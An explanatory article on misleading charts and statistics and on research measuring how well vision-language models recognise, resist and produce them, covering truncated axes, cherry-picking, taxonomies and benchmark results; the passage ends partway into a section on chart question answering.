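# How language models detect and produce misleading charts and statistics

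## How accurate numbers mislead, and what is asked of a model

A chart or statistic is misleading when it leads readers to a conclusion that the underlying data do not support. Some misleading presentations contain false numbers, but many use accurate numbers and mislead through the choice of scale, period, comparison or wording. Popular books on the subject go back to Darrell Huff's *How to Lie with Statistics* (1954), which collects examples from newspapers. Edward Tufte's *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information* (1983) added a way to measure how far a chart departs from its data.

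Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now read and write about charts and statistics. Many are vision-language models (also called multimodal large language models), which take images as well as text. People ask them to explain a chart from the news, check a claim, write up a spreadsheet or draw a figure for a presentation. It therefore matters whether a model can be misled by accurate numbers or present them in a way that misleads people.

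### True statements, false conclusions

If a company's sales rose from 50 to 52 but its annual report gives 62, anyone with the accounts can find the error. A true statement that misleads passes the same check, because the reader infers something false from it even though nothing on the page is false.

Misleading someone with accurate numbers is a form of paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". In its example, a recruiter has interviewed ten candidates and found only one, Claire, fit for the job. While negotiating with her, the recruiter truthfully says that more than 100 people applied and that the ten interviewed had the strongest credentials. Claire concludes that the recruiter has other good candidates and bargains accordingly.

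Research on deception had mostly distinguished between making false claims (lies by commission) and staying silent about something relevant (lies by omission). The recruiter fits neither description. A palterer may leave things out, but also supplies true information chosen for its effect, and so can mislead someone who was not already mistaken. A chart that starts in a convenient year can mislead in the same way, because it omits the earlier years and shows the later ones.

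Paltering in the full sense requires an intent to mislead, so the word is awkward to apply to machines. An experiment can establish what instruction a model received, what it wrote or drew, and what a reader would conclude from the result. It is much harder to establish whether the model intended that conclusion, but most questions about misleading charts do not depend on the model's intent.

### Three small examples

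Suppose a firm sold 50 units last year and 52 this year. On a bar chart whose vertical axis starts at 48, the first bar is 2 units high and the second is 4, so the second is twice as tall. Tufte's *lie factor* is the size of the effect in the graphic divided by the size of the effect in the data, so a faithful graphic has a lie factor of 1. Here the bars grow by (4 − 2)/2, or 100%, and sales grow by (52 − 50)/50, or 4%, so the lie factor is 25.

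Suppose two bars have values *a* and *b* on an axis that starts at *t*. The visible growth is (*b* − *a*)/(*a* − *t*), and the real growth is (*b* − *a*)/*a*. Dividing the visible growth by the real growth gives the lie factor, *a*/(*a* − *t*), which depends only on how close the start of the axis is to the top of the first bar. If the first bar is 50, starting the axis at 25 doubles the apparent growth, starting it at 40 multiplies it by 5, and starting it at 48 multiplies it by 25. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News chart of tax rates in which one bar is six times as tall as its neighbour although its value is only 1.13 times as large, which gives a lie factor of about 38.

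The second example misleads even when the chart is drawn accurately. A series runs 100, 110, 90, 95, 99 over five years. By the final year, it has risen 10% from the third year, fallen 1% from the first and fallen 10% from the second. All three figures are correct. Choosing the one that suits the argument is *cherry-picking*, which means showing only the periods, groups or results that support a claim. Tufte's measure does not detect this, because a bar chart of the last three years with an axis starting at zero would have a lie factor of exactly 1.

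In a third example, a risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The risk has doubled in relative terms and risen by 0.01 percentage points, or one more case per 10,000 people, in absolute terms. A headline that gives only the doubling is accurate but leaves most readers with an exaggerated idea of the danger. The relative figure may be more important to a researcher looking for the cause of a disease, but the absolute figure matters more to a patient deciding whether to take a drug.

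### Design misleaders and reasoning misleaders

A *misleader* is a feature of a chart or its text that leads readers to a wrong conclusion from correct data. The axis that starts at 48 is a *design misleader* because it comes from how the chart is drawn, and redrawing the chart removes it. The convenient starting year and the doubled risk are *reasoning misleaders*, which come from what the title, the caption or the selection of data leads the reader to infer. Redrawing the chart can't correct these, because the reader needs the missing years in the first case and the base rate in the second.

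The most widely used catalogue of such features comes from Lo, Gupta and colleagues' *Misinformed by Visualization* (2022). They collected 129,125 images from three search engines and four social media platforms by looking for charts that people had described with words such as "misleading" or "deceptive". They then examined images in random order, labelling whatever was wrong, until 100 labelled charts in a row yielded no new kind of problem. By that point they had looked at 6,500 images and labelled 1,143 charts with 74 kinds of issue. They sorted these into 12 categories and assigned each category to the stage of making or reading a chart at which the problem enters.

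| Stage | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Faulty data; statistical manipulation | Selective data; totals where per-person figures belong |
| Visual design | Choice of axis; choice of chart; colour | Truncated axis; pie chart of things that are not parts of a whole |
| Plotting | Incomplete chart; inconsistency; unreadable canvas | Missing title; uneven spacing of tick marks |
| Perception | Visual illusion | 3D effects; values shown as areas |
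| Interpretation | False linkage; wording; hidden information | Correlation offered as cause; title that does not match the data |

Design misleaders fill most of the middle of this table. Reasoning misleaders appear at the two ends, and Lo and colleagues link them to informal fallacies such as the straw man and the false analogy. They also point out that a reader cannot detect manipulated data without knowing the context behind the chart. The same limit applies to a program. Many misleading charts in circulation also break no design rules.

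Not all 74 entries in the taxonomy are ways to deceive, because the collection also contained many charts that were merely uninformative, with no title or no units. A later taxonomy, *I Came Across a Junk* (2024), lists 76 design flaws and classes 38 of them as misinformation. Some of the 74, most clearly "dubious data", are also not about misleading uses of correct numbers. Truncated axes were the most common problem and selective data the tenth, but this ranking may understate selective data. The sample consists of charts that somebody had noticed and complained about, and a missing year of data is harder to notice than an axis that does not start at zero. Repeated postings also distort the counts. Of 19 charts with an inverted axis, 11 were copies or variants of one notorious graph of gun deaths in Florida.

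### What a truncated axis does to people

A *truncated axis*, one that does not start at zero, is also the misleader researchers have tested most on human readers. Correll and colleagues ran three online experiments. In the first, 40 people each saw 48 bar and line charts whose axes started at 0, 25 or 50%. For each chart, they rated on a five-point scale how different the first and last values were, or how quickly the values were changing. Ratings rose with each step of truncation, by an average of 0.36 points when the axis started at 25% instead of 0. The results did not differ significantly between bar and line charts.

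The second experiment, with 32 people, tried to make the truncation obvious, either by putting a visible break in the axis and the bars or by fading out the bottom of the bars. Neither design lowered the ratings significantly. In the third, 25 people had to type in the values of the first and last bars before giving their rating, so they could hardly ignore the axis labels. Their estimates of the change between the two bars were no worse on charts with more truncation, but they still rated the change as larger. Huff had written of such graphs that "nothing has been falsified—except the impression that it gives", and the third experiment comes close to separating that impression from people's reading of the numbers.

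The samples were small, and the charts had no subject matter. How different two values are "subjectively" also has no correct answer, so the ratings show that people judge the same data inconsistently, but not which judgement was right. The inconsistency looks robust. Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, found it in 83.5% of participants across five studies. It persisted after they taught people about truncation, and doctoral students in quantitative fields showed it too.

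Huff's remedy was to start every axis at zero. Several later writers, including Tufte, reject this rule for line charts or for data over time. They argue that a truncated axis falsifies a bar chart because bars show values by length, but a line shows values by position, which remains correct wherever the axis begins. The standard example is a chart of global temperature that *National Review* magazine tweeted. Its axis starts at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which makes the planet's warming almost invisible.

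In the first of the three experiments, truncation exaggerated readers' impressions of line charts as much as of bar charts, which weakens the reasoning about lengths and positions. The temperature example still holds. A change of one or two degrees is small relative to the thermometer reading but has large consequences, and a designer has to decide which of these the chart should convey. Correll and colleagues therefore do not classify charts as honest or dishonest by their axes.

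The effect of a truncated axis also depends on what the reader wants to know. Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, gave 122 people charts with pairs of bars for profits in 2020 and 2021 and assigned each person one of four tasks. People asked which of two months showed the larger difference in profit did equally well with and without truncation. For people comparing percentage changes, the chance of a correct answer fell by about 12.5 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 19.5) when truncation reversed the apparent order of the changes. Milder truncation, which preserved the order, did not measurably reduce their accuracy. To see how the order can reverse, suppose April profits rose from 50 to 60 and May profits from 80 to 100. May has both the larger gain (20 against 10) and the faster growth (25% against 20%). On an axis that starts at 40, the April bars are 10 and 20 units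 high and the May bars are 40 and 60. May's gain still looks twice as large as April's, but April's profits appear to have doubled while May's appear to have grown by half.

The same chart can serve one question and mislead on another, so a label of "misleading" is incomplete until someone specifies the question. Whether a chart misleads also depends on what its readers are used to. Lo and colleagues recount that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people thought logarithmic scales were misleading because they flattened the curve of cases, while people used to such scales thought linear ones were misleading. Software for checking charts has to allow for these differences. *MisVisFix* (Das and Mueller, 2025), a tool that uses language models to find and repair flaws in charts, sorts problems into major, minor and "potential", the last for features that may cause trouble depending on context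 or audience. Researchers testing models usually fix one question per chart, which makes scoring possible but makes the result depend on their assumption about the reader's purpose.

### What a vision-language model receives

A vision-language model that receives a chart as an image gets only the picture, without the table of values, such as 50 and 52, that a person would see in a spreadsheet. In the usual design, the system cuts the image into a grid of small squares, called patches. One patch may contain the top edge of a bar, another part of a gridline, and another the printed characters "48". A neural network converts each patch into a list of numbers, and the language model processes these lists together with the words of the prompt.

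If the designer printed the values above the bars, the model can read them as text. Otherwise it has to estimate them from the height of each bar against the tick marks. A truncated chart is therefore an easier test with printed values than without them, since the model can answer correctly without using the bars.

A model can also write out a data table as a separate step. Das and Mueller prompted models to extract the data from a chart, sort them, and then answer questions. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) tested several methods, including passing the extracted table to a second, text-only model without the image. A table has no axis, so this removes the effect of a truncated axis if the extraction is accurate. It doesn't help with a reasoning misleader. The entries 90, 95 and 99 still suggest growth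 in a table, and the table omits the same two years as the chart.

### Recognition, resistance and production

Experiments on how models handle misleading numbers measure three abilities. The chart whose axis starts at 48 can illustrate all three.

*Recognition* is a model's ability to say, when asked, that a presentation misleads and why. For example, if a chart has a misleading axis and the prompt is "Is anything wrong with this chart?", a good answer identifies the axis as the problem. *How Good (Or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?* (Lo and Qu, 2024) tested four models on up to 21 kinds of issue. Researchers score such tests by precision, the share of flagged charts that are misleading, and recall, the share of misleading charts that the model flags. They need both measures because a model that flags every chart has perfect recall, even though it can't tell which charts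 mislead.

*Resistance* is the ability to draw the right conclusion from a misleading presentation without a warning. The prompt is an ordinary question, such as "By how much did sales grow?", and the right answer is 4%. Researchers usually measure resistance with *chart question answering*, in which a model or a person answers factual questions from a chart. Scores on misleading charts mean little without scores on honest ones, since a model that reads all charts badly will also fail on misleading ones. When a question has no factual answer, an experimenter can show the same data with a truncated and an untruncated axis and see whether the ratings differ, as in the studies of human readers.

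*Production* means making a misleading presentation. A user may ask for one openly ("make this growth look dramatic"), may only reveal which result they want, or may ask for a plain chart and get a misleading one anyway.

Being able to recognize a misleading chart does not guarantee resistance to it, and the clearest evidence comes from human readers. In the first experiment by Correll and colleagues, 78% of participants correctly answered a test question about a truncated axis, yet truncation still raised the group's ratings. A model could also be misled for a further reason. It may apply what it knows about truncated axes only when asked to look for flaws, because a request for a growth figure does not direct it to the axis.

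A model can also resist a misleading chart without recognizing that it is misleading. If it reads "50" and "52" off the labels and calculates the increase, it gets 4% whether or not it has detected where the axis starts. It would pass the test but might not warn a user about the chart.

Whether a model produces misleading charts depends on what it does as well as on what it knows. A model needs to know that starting an axis at 48 exaggerates a difference both to object to such a chart and to draw one on request. A model that gets better at recognizing misleading charts could therefore also get better at making them. A refusal to draw the chart is evidence about how the developers trained the model, but it doesn't show whether the model could have drawn it. A model can also produce the same chart without knowing that it misleads. Much plotting software fits the axis to the range of the data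 by default, so a model that accepts the default may exaggerate a difference without being asked to.

Scoring production is also harder than scoring the other two. The experimenter has to check both whether the numbers in the output are correct and what a reader would conclude from them. If the experimenter checked only the numbers, the bars of 50 and 52, the growth of 10% and the doubled risk would all pass.

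## Asking models to spot design flaws in charts

Recognition is the easiest of the three abilities to test, because it only requires showing a model a chart and asking whether anything is wrong with it. Lo and Qu tested four vision-language models this way in 2024: the version of GPT-4 then behind ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and LLaVA-NeXT, a small open-source model. Newer systems have replaced all four, but the experiment is still worth examining because it is small enough to check by hand and because later, larger studies found the same problem, that models object to sound charts as well as misleading ones.

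### A test with 27 charts

Lo and Qu took their misleading charts from the collection on which Lo and colleagues based their taxonomy, and their valid ones from an older set of charts from news organizations, government bodies and similar sources. The first experiment covered five common issues: truncated axes, 3D effects, missing titles, dual axes (two vertical axes with different scales on one chart) and misrepresentation (bars or slices whose sizes do not match the numbers printed on them). Lo and Qu used half of the charts to develop the prompts and the remaining 27, 15 misleading and 12 valid, for the test.

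The first prompt was "Does this chart depict data truthfully or misleadingly?", with instructions to choose one answer and name the issues. ChatGPT answered "misleading" for all 15 misleading charts, a recall of 1.00, but also for 9 of the 12 valid charts. Its precision was therefore 0.63 (15 of 24 flagged charts), and its accuracy was 67% (18 of 27 charts).

The other models did worse. Copilot and LLaVA-NeXT each recognized only one of the valid charts as valid. Gemini had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.56 (15/27), the same scores it would get by calling every chart misleading.

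### What the false alarms would mean in use

A precision of 0.63 sounds tolerable, but it depends on the mix of charts in the test, more than half of which were misleading. Someone who checks every chart in a newspaper or a company report will meet a much smaller share. Let *m* be the share of charts that mislead, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of valid charts that the model flags. Then

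precision = *rm* / (*rm* + *f*(1 − *m*)).

ChatGPT flagged every misleading chart (*r* = 1) and 9 of the 12 valid ones (*f* = 0.75). Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of charts are misleading. At those rates, out of 1,000 charts, the model would flag all 50 misleading ones and about 712 of the 950 valid ones. About 7% of its flags (50 of 762) would be correct.

Twelve valid charts are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. An exact 95% interval around 9 false alarms out of 12 runs from about 43% to 95%. At the low end 11% of the flags would be right, and at the high end 5%. Even at 11%, users of such a warning system would soon learn either to ignore the warnings or to distrust charts in general. Models also tend to flag valid statistical claims in prose.

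Some of this may come from the question, since "Truthfully or misleadingly?" offers no middle answer. Lo and Qu therefore also tried a five-point scale with "not enough information" in the middle. Copilot chose the midpoint for 21 of the 27 charts and judged the other six correctly. Precision and recall excluded the undecided charts, so Copilot scored perfectly on both even though its accuracy fell to 22%.

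### Why a checklist helped with naming but not with judging

The third prompt began with factual questions about the chart, such as whether it had a title, used 3D effects or, if it was a bar chart, had an axis starting at zero. It then listed guidelines for the model to check the chart against. With this prompt, ChatGPT named the right issue in 14 of the 15 misleading charts (93%), up from 7 (47%) with the direct question. Its accuracy stayed at 67%, and its precision and recall were also unchanged.

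The two results are compatible because they concern different charts. Lo and Qu used only misleading charts to score how well models named issues, and ChatGPT had already flagged all of those charts. Its accuracy could therefore improve only on the valid charts. A checklist is little help there because it gives the model more reasons to object but doesn't show when breaking a rule is harmless.

For the misleading charts, the checklist directed the model to features it had missed. Under the direct question, no model seemed to treat a missing title as a problem, although several answers mentioned a lack of context. A prompt that includes "Does the chart have a title?" makes that omission hard to miss. The scoring may also account for some of the gain. Lo and Qu searched the earlier free-form answers for keywords, and matches were easier to find with the checklist because the models repeated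 the names they had been given. Only ChatGPT's score doubled. Gemini's rose from 47% to 67%, and Copilot's stayed at 60%.

### Longer lists of issues

In their second experiment, Lo and Qu extended the list to ten issues, including missing legends, uneven tick marks and selective data. The test set had 30 misleading charts and the same 12 valid ones. This time the models rated each issue as major, minor or potential, and a chart counted as misleading only if the model reported a major issue.

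Given a bare checklist, ChatGPT flagged 25 of the 30 misleading charts and 6 of the 12 valid ones. Lo and Qu then put factual questions before the checklist and spread them over three rounds of conversation, because models that received everything at once tended to skip to the end. With this change, ChatGPT flagged only 1 of the valid charts, but also only 16 of the misleading ones. At those rates, if 5% of charts were misleading, about a quarter of the charts ChatGPT flagged would actually be misleading.

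With these split questions, ChatGPT mentioned the right issue for 87% of the misleading charts, although it called only 53% of them misleading. In many cases it had evidently found the flaw but rated it as minor or potential. Recall therefore depends on how serious a flaw must be to count, and the experimenter's scoring rule determines that threshold as much as the model does.

The third experiment covered 21 issues, with 63 misleading charts and 12 valid ones. The most effective prompt, about 6,500 characters long, again split the questions into rounds. With it, ChatGPT flagged 42 of the misleading charts and 1 of the valid ones, and named the right issue 70% of the time. With a shorter prompt asking directly for a list of issues, it flagged 56 of the misleading charts but also 9 of the valid ones. In another version, Lo and Qu dropped questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant,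 such as questions about the axes of a pie chart. ChatGPT then named the right issue only 44% of the time.

The shorter prompt had a higher F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at 0.88 against 0.79. Copilot scored 0.91 by flagging 74 of the 75 charts, and the one it cleared was misleading. Because 84% of the charts in the test set mislead, answering "misleading" every time would give a precision of 0.84, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.91. Lo and Qu warn about Copilot's figure, but the same caution applies to any high F1 on a test set of mostly misleading charts.

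The factual questions also showed where the models misread charts. Averaged over models and prompts, answers were right 97% of the time on whether a chart had 3D effects and 95% on whether it had two vertical axes, but only 57% on where the vertical axis began and ended and 50% on the number of colours. A model that can't read where an axis starts can't reliably tell whether it is truncated. Models also sometimes read a chart correctly but judged it wrongly, for example by noting that a title was missing and then leaving it off their list of problems. They were surprisingly good at spotting parodies with invented data. In one case, ChatGPT noticed a satirical web address printed on the chart.

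### Charts from social media

Lo and Qu had only three test charts for each issue. Alexander, Nanda and colleagues (2024) used 730 instances of design misleaders and 888 of reasoning misleaders in *Can GPT-4 Models Detect Misleading Visualizations?* These came from posts on the social media platform X that Lisnic and colleagues had labelled. The models received the text of each post along with its chart, which matters because reasoning misleaders are often in the wording of the post.

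The study compared three OpenAI models (GPT-4V, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini) in four experiments, each with more guidance than the last. The models detected misleading charts with moderate accuracy when given no definitions or examples. Adding definitions of the misleaders notably improved their performance. GPT-4o and GPT-4V performed about equally well, and slightly better than GPT-4o mini.

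As in the checklist experiment, a list of possible flaws helps models find them. But a user who can supply the right definition already knows much of what the model is supposed to point out. Comparing models on these posts is also difficult because access to them requires a paid service and users often delete them.

### Misviz, a shared set of real charts

*Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) introduced Misviz, an open benchmark for such comparisons. It contains 2,604 real charts, of which 1,791 are misleading. Of the misleading charts, 353 come from Lo and colleagues' collection, 964 from WTF Visualizations (a website that collects bad charts), and 474 from the Reddit forum r/dataisugly. The valid charts come from its sister forum, r/dataisbeautiful.

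Tonglet and colleagues kept 12 of the 74 issues in Lo and colleagues' taxonomy. They dropped issues that are rare, that confuse readers without deceiving them (such as missing titles), or that require special knowledge. The last group includes a map of American politics with red for Democrats and blue for Republicans, which misleads only readers who know the usual colours. All 12 remaining issues are design misleaders. Tonglet and colleagues list the lack of reasoning misleaders as a limitation and expect that detecting those would take very different methods.

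Paid annotators with doctorates labelled the charts from r/dataisugly and checked that those from r/dataisbeautiful were sound. On 30 charts that all of them labelled, they agreed only moderately about which misleaders were present (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more about whether a supposedly valid chart was valid (0.78). Some of the errors counted against models are therefore in cases where educated people also disagree.

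Another weakness is that the valid and misleading charts come from different sources. Charts on a forum for admired charts share a polished style, and a model could use that style as a clue without examining the axes.

### Scores on the real charts

Tonglet and colleagues gave each model a chart and definitions of the 12 misleaders, and asked it to list up to three of them or answer "no misleader", without explaining its answer. *Exact match* in the table below is the share of misleading charts for which the model named all the right misleaders and no others.

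| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.9% | 66.1% | 33.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 73.7% | 73.9% | 95.9% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3% | 76.6% | 86.5% | 26.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.1% | 68.5% | 86.8% | 22.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 59.2% | 76.5% | 59.4% | 28.5% |
| InternVL3-78B | 55.6% | 68.1% | 67.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.0% | 69.5% | 57.3% | 21.8% |
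| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.2% | 84.6% | 78.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.1% | 84.5% | 94.3% | 53.6% |
| o3 | 83.5% | 86.7% | 90.1% | 58.9% |

About 69% of the charts in Misviz are misleading, so a model that always answered "misleading" would be 69% accurate. Five of the ten models score below that, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 score clearly above it. Those two models were released in April 2025, and the Misviz scores include no models released in 2026, so the best current systems may well do better.

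Flagging a chart as misleading is weak evidence that a model has recognized the flaw. Qwen2.5-VL-32B flagged 96% of the misleading charts but gave the exact reason for fewer than 5%. The model that gave the exact reason most often, o3, flagged 90% and gave the reason for 59%.

False alarms had become less frequent since Lo and Qu's first test but still occurred. The precision and recall in the table imply that GPT-4.1 flagged roughly 38% of the valid charts and o3 roughly 30%. If only 5% of charts were misleading, about 11% of GPT-4.1's flags and 13% of o3's would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct at that rate, a model with o3's recall would have to flag fewer than 5% of valid charts.

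Definitions helped less reliably than they had with the GPT-4 models. When Tonglet and colleagues added definitions to the names of the misleaders, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's exact matches on a separate set of charts rose from 15.7% to 23.2%, but InternVL3-38B's fell from 29.2% to 25.5%.

### Which flaws the models get right

Tonglet and colleagues also give some evidence on individual misleaders. To try to enlarge the benchmark automatically, they ran Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the remaining unlabelled images in Lo and colleagues' collection, then checked ten charts for each label it had assigned by hand. The last column below shows how many of the ten it labelled correctly.

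| Misleader | What is wrong | Share of Misviz charts | Right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Sizes do not match the printed values | 32.6% | 4 |
| 3D | Depth effects distort sizes | 14.0% | 10 |
| Truncated axis | Axis starts above zero | 8.7% | 2 |
| Inappropriate pie chart | Slices are not parts of one whole | 6.2% | 6 |
| Inconsistent tick intervals | Even spacing, uneven values | 5.1% | 9 |
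| Dual axis | Two vertical axes with different scales | 3.0% | 3 |
| Inconsistent binning | Groups cover unequal ranges | 2.8% | 4 |
| Discretized variable | Map colours exaggerate small differences | 1.9% | 7 |
| Inappropriate line chart | Line joins unrelated categories | 1.8% | 0 |
| Inappropriate item order | Dates or items out of sequence | 1.5% | 2 |
| Inverted axis | Values run the unusual way | 1.2% | 2 |
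| Inappropriate axis range | Range hides or inflates a trend | 1.1% | 3 |

With ten charts per row, these figures are rough. Two out of ten is compatible with a true precision between 3% and 56%. The figures also don't measure how many flaws the model missed. Still, they vary widely, and the result for truncated axes is striking because this is the best-known misleader and the most common in Lo and colleagues' collection. Models may apply this criticism too freely because it is so familiar.

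Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4.1's wrong answers on real charts and traced 14 to misused definitions. For example, the model reported that pie slices did not add up to 100 when the labels were absolute numbers rather than percentages. In another ten cases, it misjudged the size of bars or slices, which a model must measure to detect misrepresentation. Only two errors came from misread axes.

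### Checking axes by rule

Before researchers turned to language models, they tried to catch misleading charts with *linters*. In programming, a linter scans code for likely mistakes; a chart linter checks a chart against a list of design rules. McNutt and Kindlmann wrote one for matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, and VizLinter does the same for charts written in the Vega-Lite format. Both work on the instructions that produced the chart, so they can warn its designer but not a reader who has only the picture. Other researchers have built linters for images, which must first recover the chart's data or axes from the picture. An error at that stage carries over into every later check.

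Tonglet and colleagues wrote a linter of this second type. It uses a table with one row for each tick mark, giving the tick's axis, its position in the sequence, its printed label and its distance along the axis. If four evenly spaced ticks are labeled 10, 20, 40 and 45, the values increase by 10, 20 and 5, so the linter reports inconsistent tick intervals. If the lowest label on a vertical axis is 48, it reports a truncated axis. It has similar rules for inverted axes, dual axes, inconsistent bins and dates in the wrong order.

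It cannot detect the other six misleaders, because they depend on the drawn shapes or on the chart's meaning. It also applies Huff's old truncation rule to any vertical axis, so it would flag line charts that many designers would defend.

Tonglet and colleagues retrained DePlot, a model that converts charts into data tables, to extract the axis table from an image. They also trained two classifiers that assign a chart one of the 12 labels or "no misleader". One used only the image, and the other also used the extracted axis table.

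### Synthetic charts and the gap to real ones

Training these systems required far more charts than Misviz contains, so the team generated a second set, Misviz-synth. They took real tables from Wikipedia and Our World in Data, chose columns suitable for a bar, line or pie chart, and had a program plot each table with one misleader or none. They varied fonts, colours and layouts at random. The published abstract by Tonglet and colleagues gives 81,814 synthetic charts, while the project page for *Is this chart lying to me?* gives 57,665.

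Because the program drew the charts, exact axis information was available for bar and line charts. The next table compares the methods on synthetic charts and on the real bar, line and pie charts in Misviz.

| Method | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, real | Exact match, synthetic | Exact match, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 85.2% | 42.0% | 52.3% |
| o3 | 71.9% | 84.9% | 51.3% | 59.4% |
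| Linter, true axis table | 77.5% | n/a | 69.2% | n/a |
| Linter, extracted axis table | 79.3% | 62.9% | 67.4% | 3.1% |
| Classifier, image only | 79.2% | 69.6% | 76.8% | 27.1% |
| Classifier, image and extracted axes | 81.6% | 64.3% | 80.4% | 22.1% |

The specialised methods perform best on synthetic charts but fall far behind on real ones. The linter's exact matches fall from 67.4% to 3.1% because DePlot had learned from charts made with a single plotting library and could not read the axes of screenshots, magazine graphics and photographs of television screens. Because of the same errors, the classifier that used the extracted axes did worse on real charts than the one that used only the image.

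The general-purpose models GPT-4.1 and o3 show the opposite pattern and do worse on synthetic charts. Because 78% of those charts are misleading, both models score lower than they would by flagging every chart. Synthetic charts often have long axes with many tick marks, which models read badly. Of 30 mistakes by GPT-4.1 on these charts, 14 came from misread axes and 13 from misapplied definitions, such as reporting a dual axis because a chart had several lines.

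The linter's advantage is its precision. Given the true axis table, the linter found 71.6% of the misleading synthetic charts, and 99.7% of its flags were correct. These figures imply a false-alarm rate below 1%, so about four in five flags would be correct even if only 5% of charts were misleading. With extracted axes, the false-alarm rate rises to about 10% and that share falls to about 29%.

These results somewhat overstate the linter's accuracy, because the same team wrote the rules that detect the flaws and the program that inserts them. High precision here means that the rules and the program agree about what counts as a flaw, but readers might disagree. Even so, the results suggest a sensible division of labour between rules and models. A plotting program has the axis's starting value, so it can warn the designer with a simple rule, while a reader with only an image has to rely on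 a model.

### Detecting, explaining and redrawing with MisVisFix

MisVisFix, a tool by Das and Mueller, has the highest reported scores. A user uploads an image of a chart, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 extracts its text and data. Das and Mueller chose Claude for this step because it answered 51 of 53 questions on a standard test of chart reading, where people average about 34. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 then each check the chart for all 74 issues in Lo and colleagues' taxonomy. As the prompt instructs, they examine the chart type, axes, colours and presentation of the data before listing the issues they find. In response to further prompts, they explain each issue and give its position, which the tool highlights on the chart.

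Both models also write code for a corrected chart. If the code fails, the tool sends the error message back to the model for another attempt. In one example, the tool replaces a pie chart that has too many similar colours with a sorted bar chart. In another, it splits a chart with two vertical axes into separate line charts. The user can ask for changes in a chat window, report a flaw that the tool missed, or upload the original data if the extraction went wrong. Uploading the data is important because a model that misreads a bar will plot the wrong value in the corrected chart, even if the design is good.

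Das and Mueller tested MisVisFix, which uses GPT-4.5 and Claude with structured prompts, on 360 misleading charts and 90 valid ones. They report a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.96 for detection. Without the structured prompts, the same two models reached an F1 of 0.69. VizLinter reached 0.61, but that comparison covered only the third or so of the charts that Das and Mueller could rebuild in the format it requires. MisVisFix's F1 was 0.98 for truncated axes, 0.97 for 3D effects, 0.96 for dual axes and 0.93 for selective data. GPT-4.5 did better on structural flaws (97.8% against 95.6%), and Claude did better on flaws that depend on context (94.2% against 89.5%).

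The tool assigned the right severity class to 87.5% of the issues it detected and highlighted the right region for 91.3%. Five visualization experts who tried it rated its detection 8.5 out of 10 on average.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Misviz, where the best model named the exact flaws in 59% of misleading charts. The prompts differ, since MisVisFix has models reason in several steps, while Tonglet and colleagues allowed only a final answer. The measures also differ, since an F1 score gives partial credit and exact match does not. Differences in the charts don't fully explain the gap. All the misleading charts in the MisVisFix test come from Lo and colleagues' collection, and on the Misviz charts from that collection, GPT-4.1 flagged 96% as misleading but named the exact flaws in only 44%.

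How the two teams prepared the images may have contributed. Tonglet and colleagues removed images that named the misleader or showed the bad chart beside a corrected one. Das and Mueller describe no such filtering. Many charts in the collection are also notorious, and a model's training data may have included them along with criticism of them. This would help explain the 0.93 for selective data, a flaw that often cannot be seen without knowing what the designer left out.

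The tool's precision of 0.94 also doesn't show how many of the 90 valid charts it wrongly flagged, because Das and Mueller count flagged issues rather than flagged charts. And because 80% of the charts in their test set are misleading, high precision is easier to reach than it would be on everyday charts.

### Asking without a hint

Nearly every prompt so far has told the model that a chart may mislead, and most have listed how. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) argues that this is unrealistic because people without training in visualization don't know which flaws to ask about, and that a prompt naming the flaws hints at the answer. The study therefore avoids leading prompts and compares models' responses to misleading charts with their responses to corrected versions. This helps guard against false alarms, since a model that makes the same complaint about both versions has not detected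 the flaw.

*True (VIS) Lies* (2026) likewise tests whether models detect misleading charts spontaneously. It covers 16 models, 15 with open weights, and also asks them which rhetorical techniques a chart uses and whether its flaws look deliberate or accidental. The paper warns that a model giving the wrong reason can leave its user trusting a flawed chart.

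## Models answering questions from misleading charts

To test whether a model resists misleading charts, researchers ask it an ordinary question about the data, as most users would, without mentioning any flaws. Tonglet and colleagues asked 19 vision-language models such questions in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (July 2026), which is separate from their work on Misviz.

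### The same kinds of question on misleading and ordinary charts

The team combined three existing tests with one of its own. CALVI and VLAT measure how well people read charts, CALVI mostly with misleading charts and VLAT with ordinary ones. CHARTOM pairs each question with two charts of the same data, one misleading and one ordinary. For its own test, the team wrote multiple-choice questions about real misleading charts from Lo and colleagues' collection.

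| Source | Questions on misleading charts | Questions on ordinary charts | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI | 45 | 15 | Invented |
| CHARTOM | 56 | 56 | Invented |
| VLAT | none | 53 | Real |
| Lo and colleagues' collection | 42 | none | Real |
| Total | 143 | 124 | |

Most of the questions are multiple-choice. Some ask for a number, with a tolerance of 5%, and a few ask the model to rank items. The probability that a random guess is correct is 1/*n* for a question with *n* options, 1/*n*! for a ranking of *n* items, and almost zero for a number. Random guessing would therefore average 25.6% accuracy on the misleading charts.

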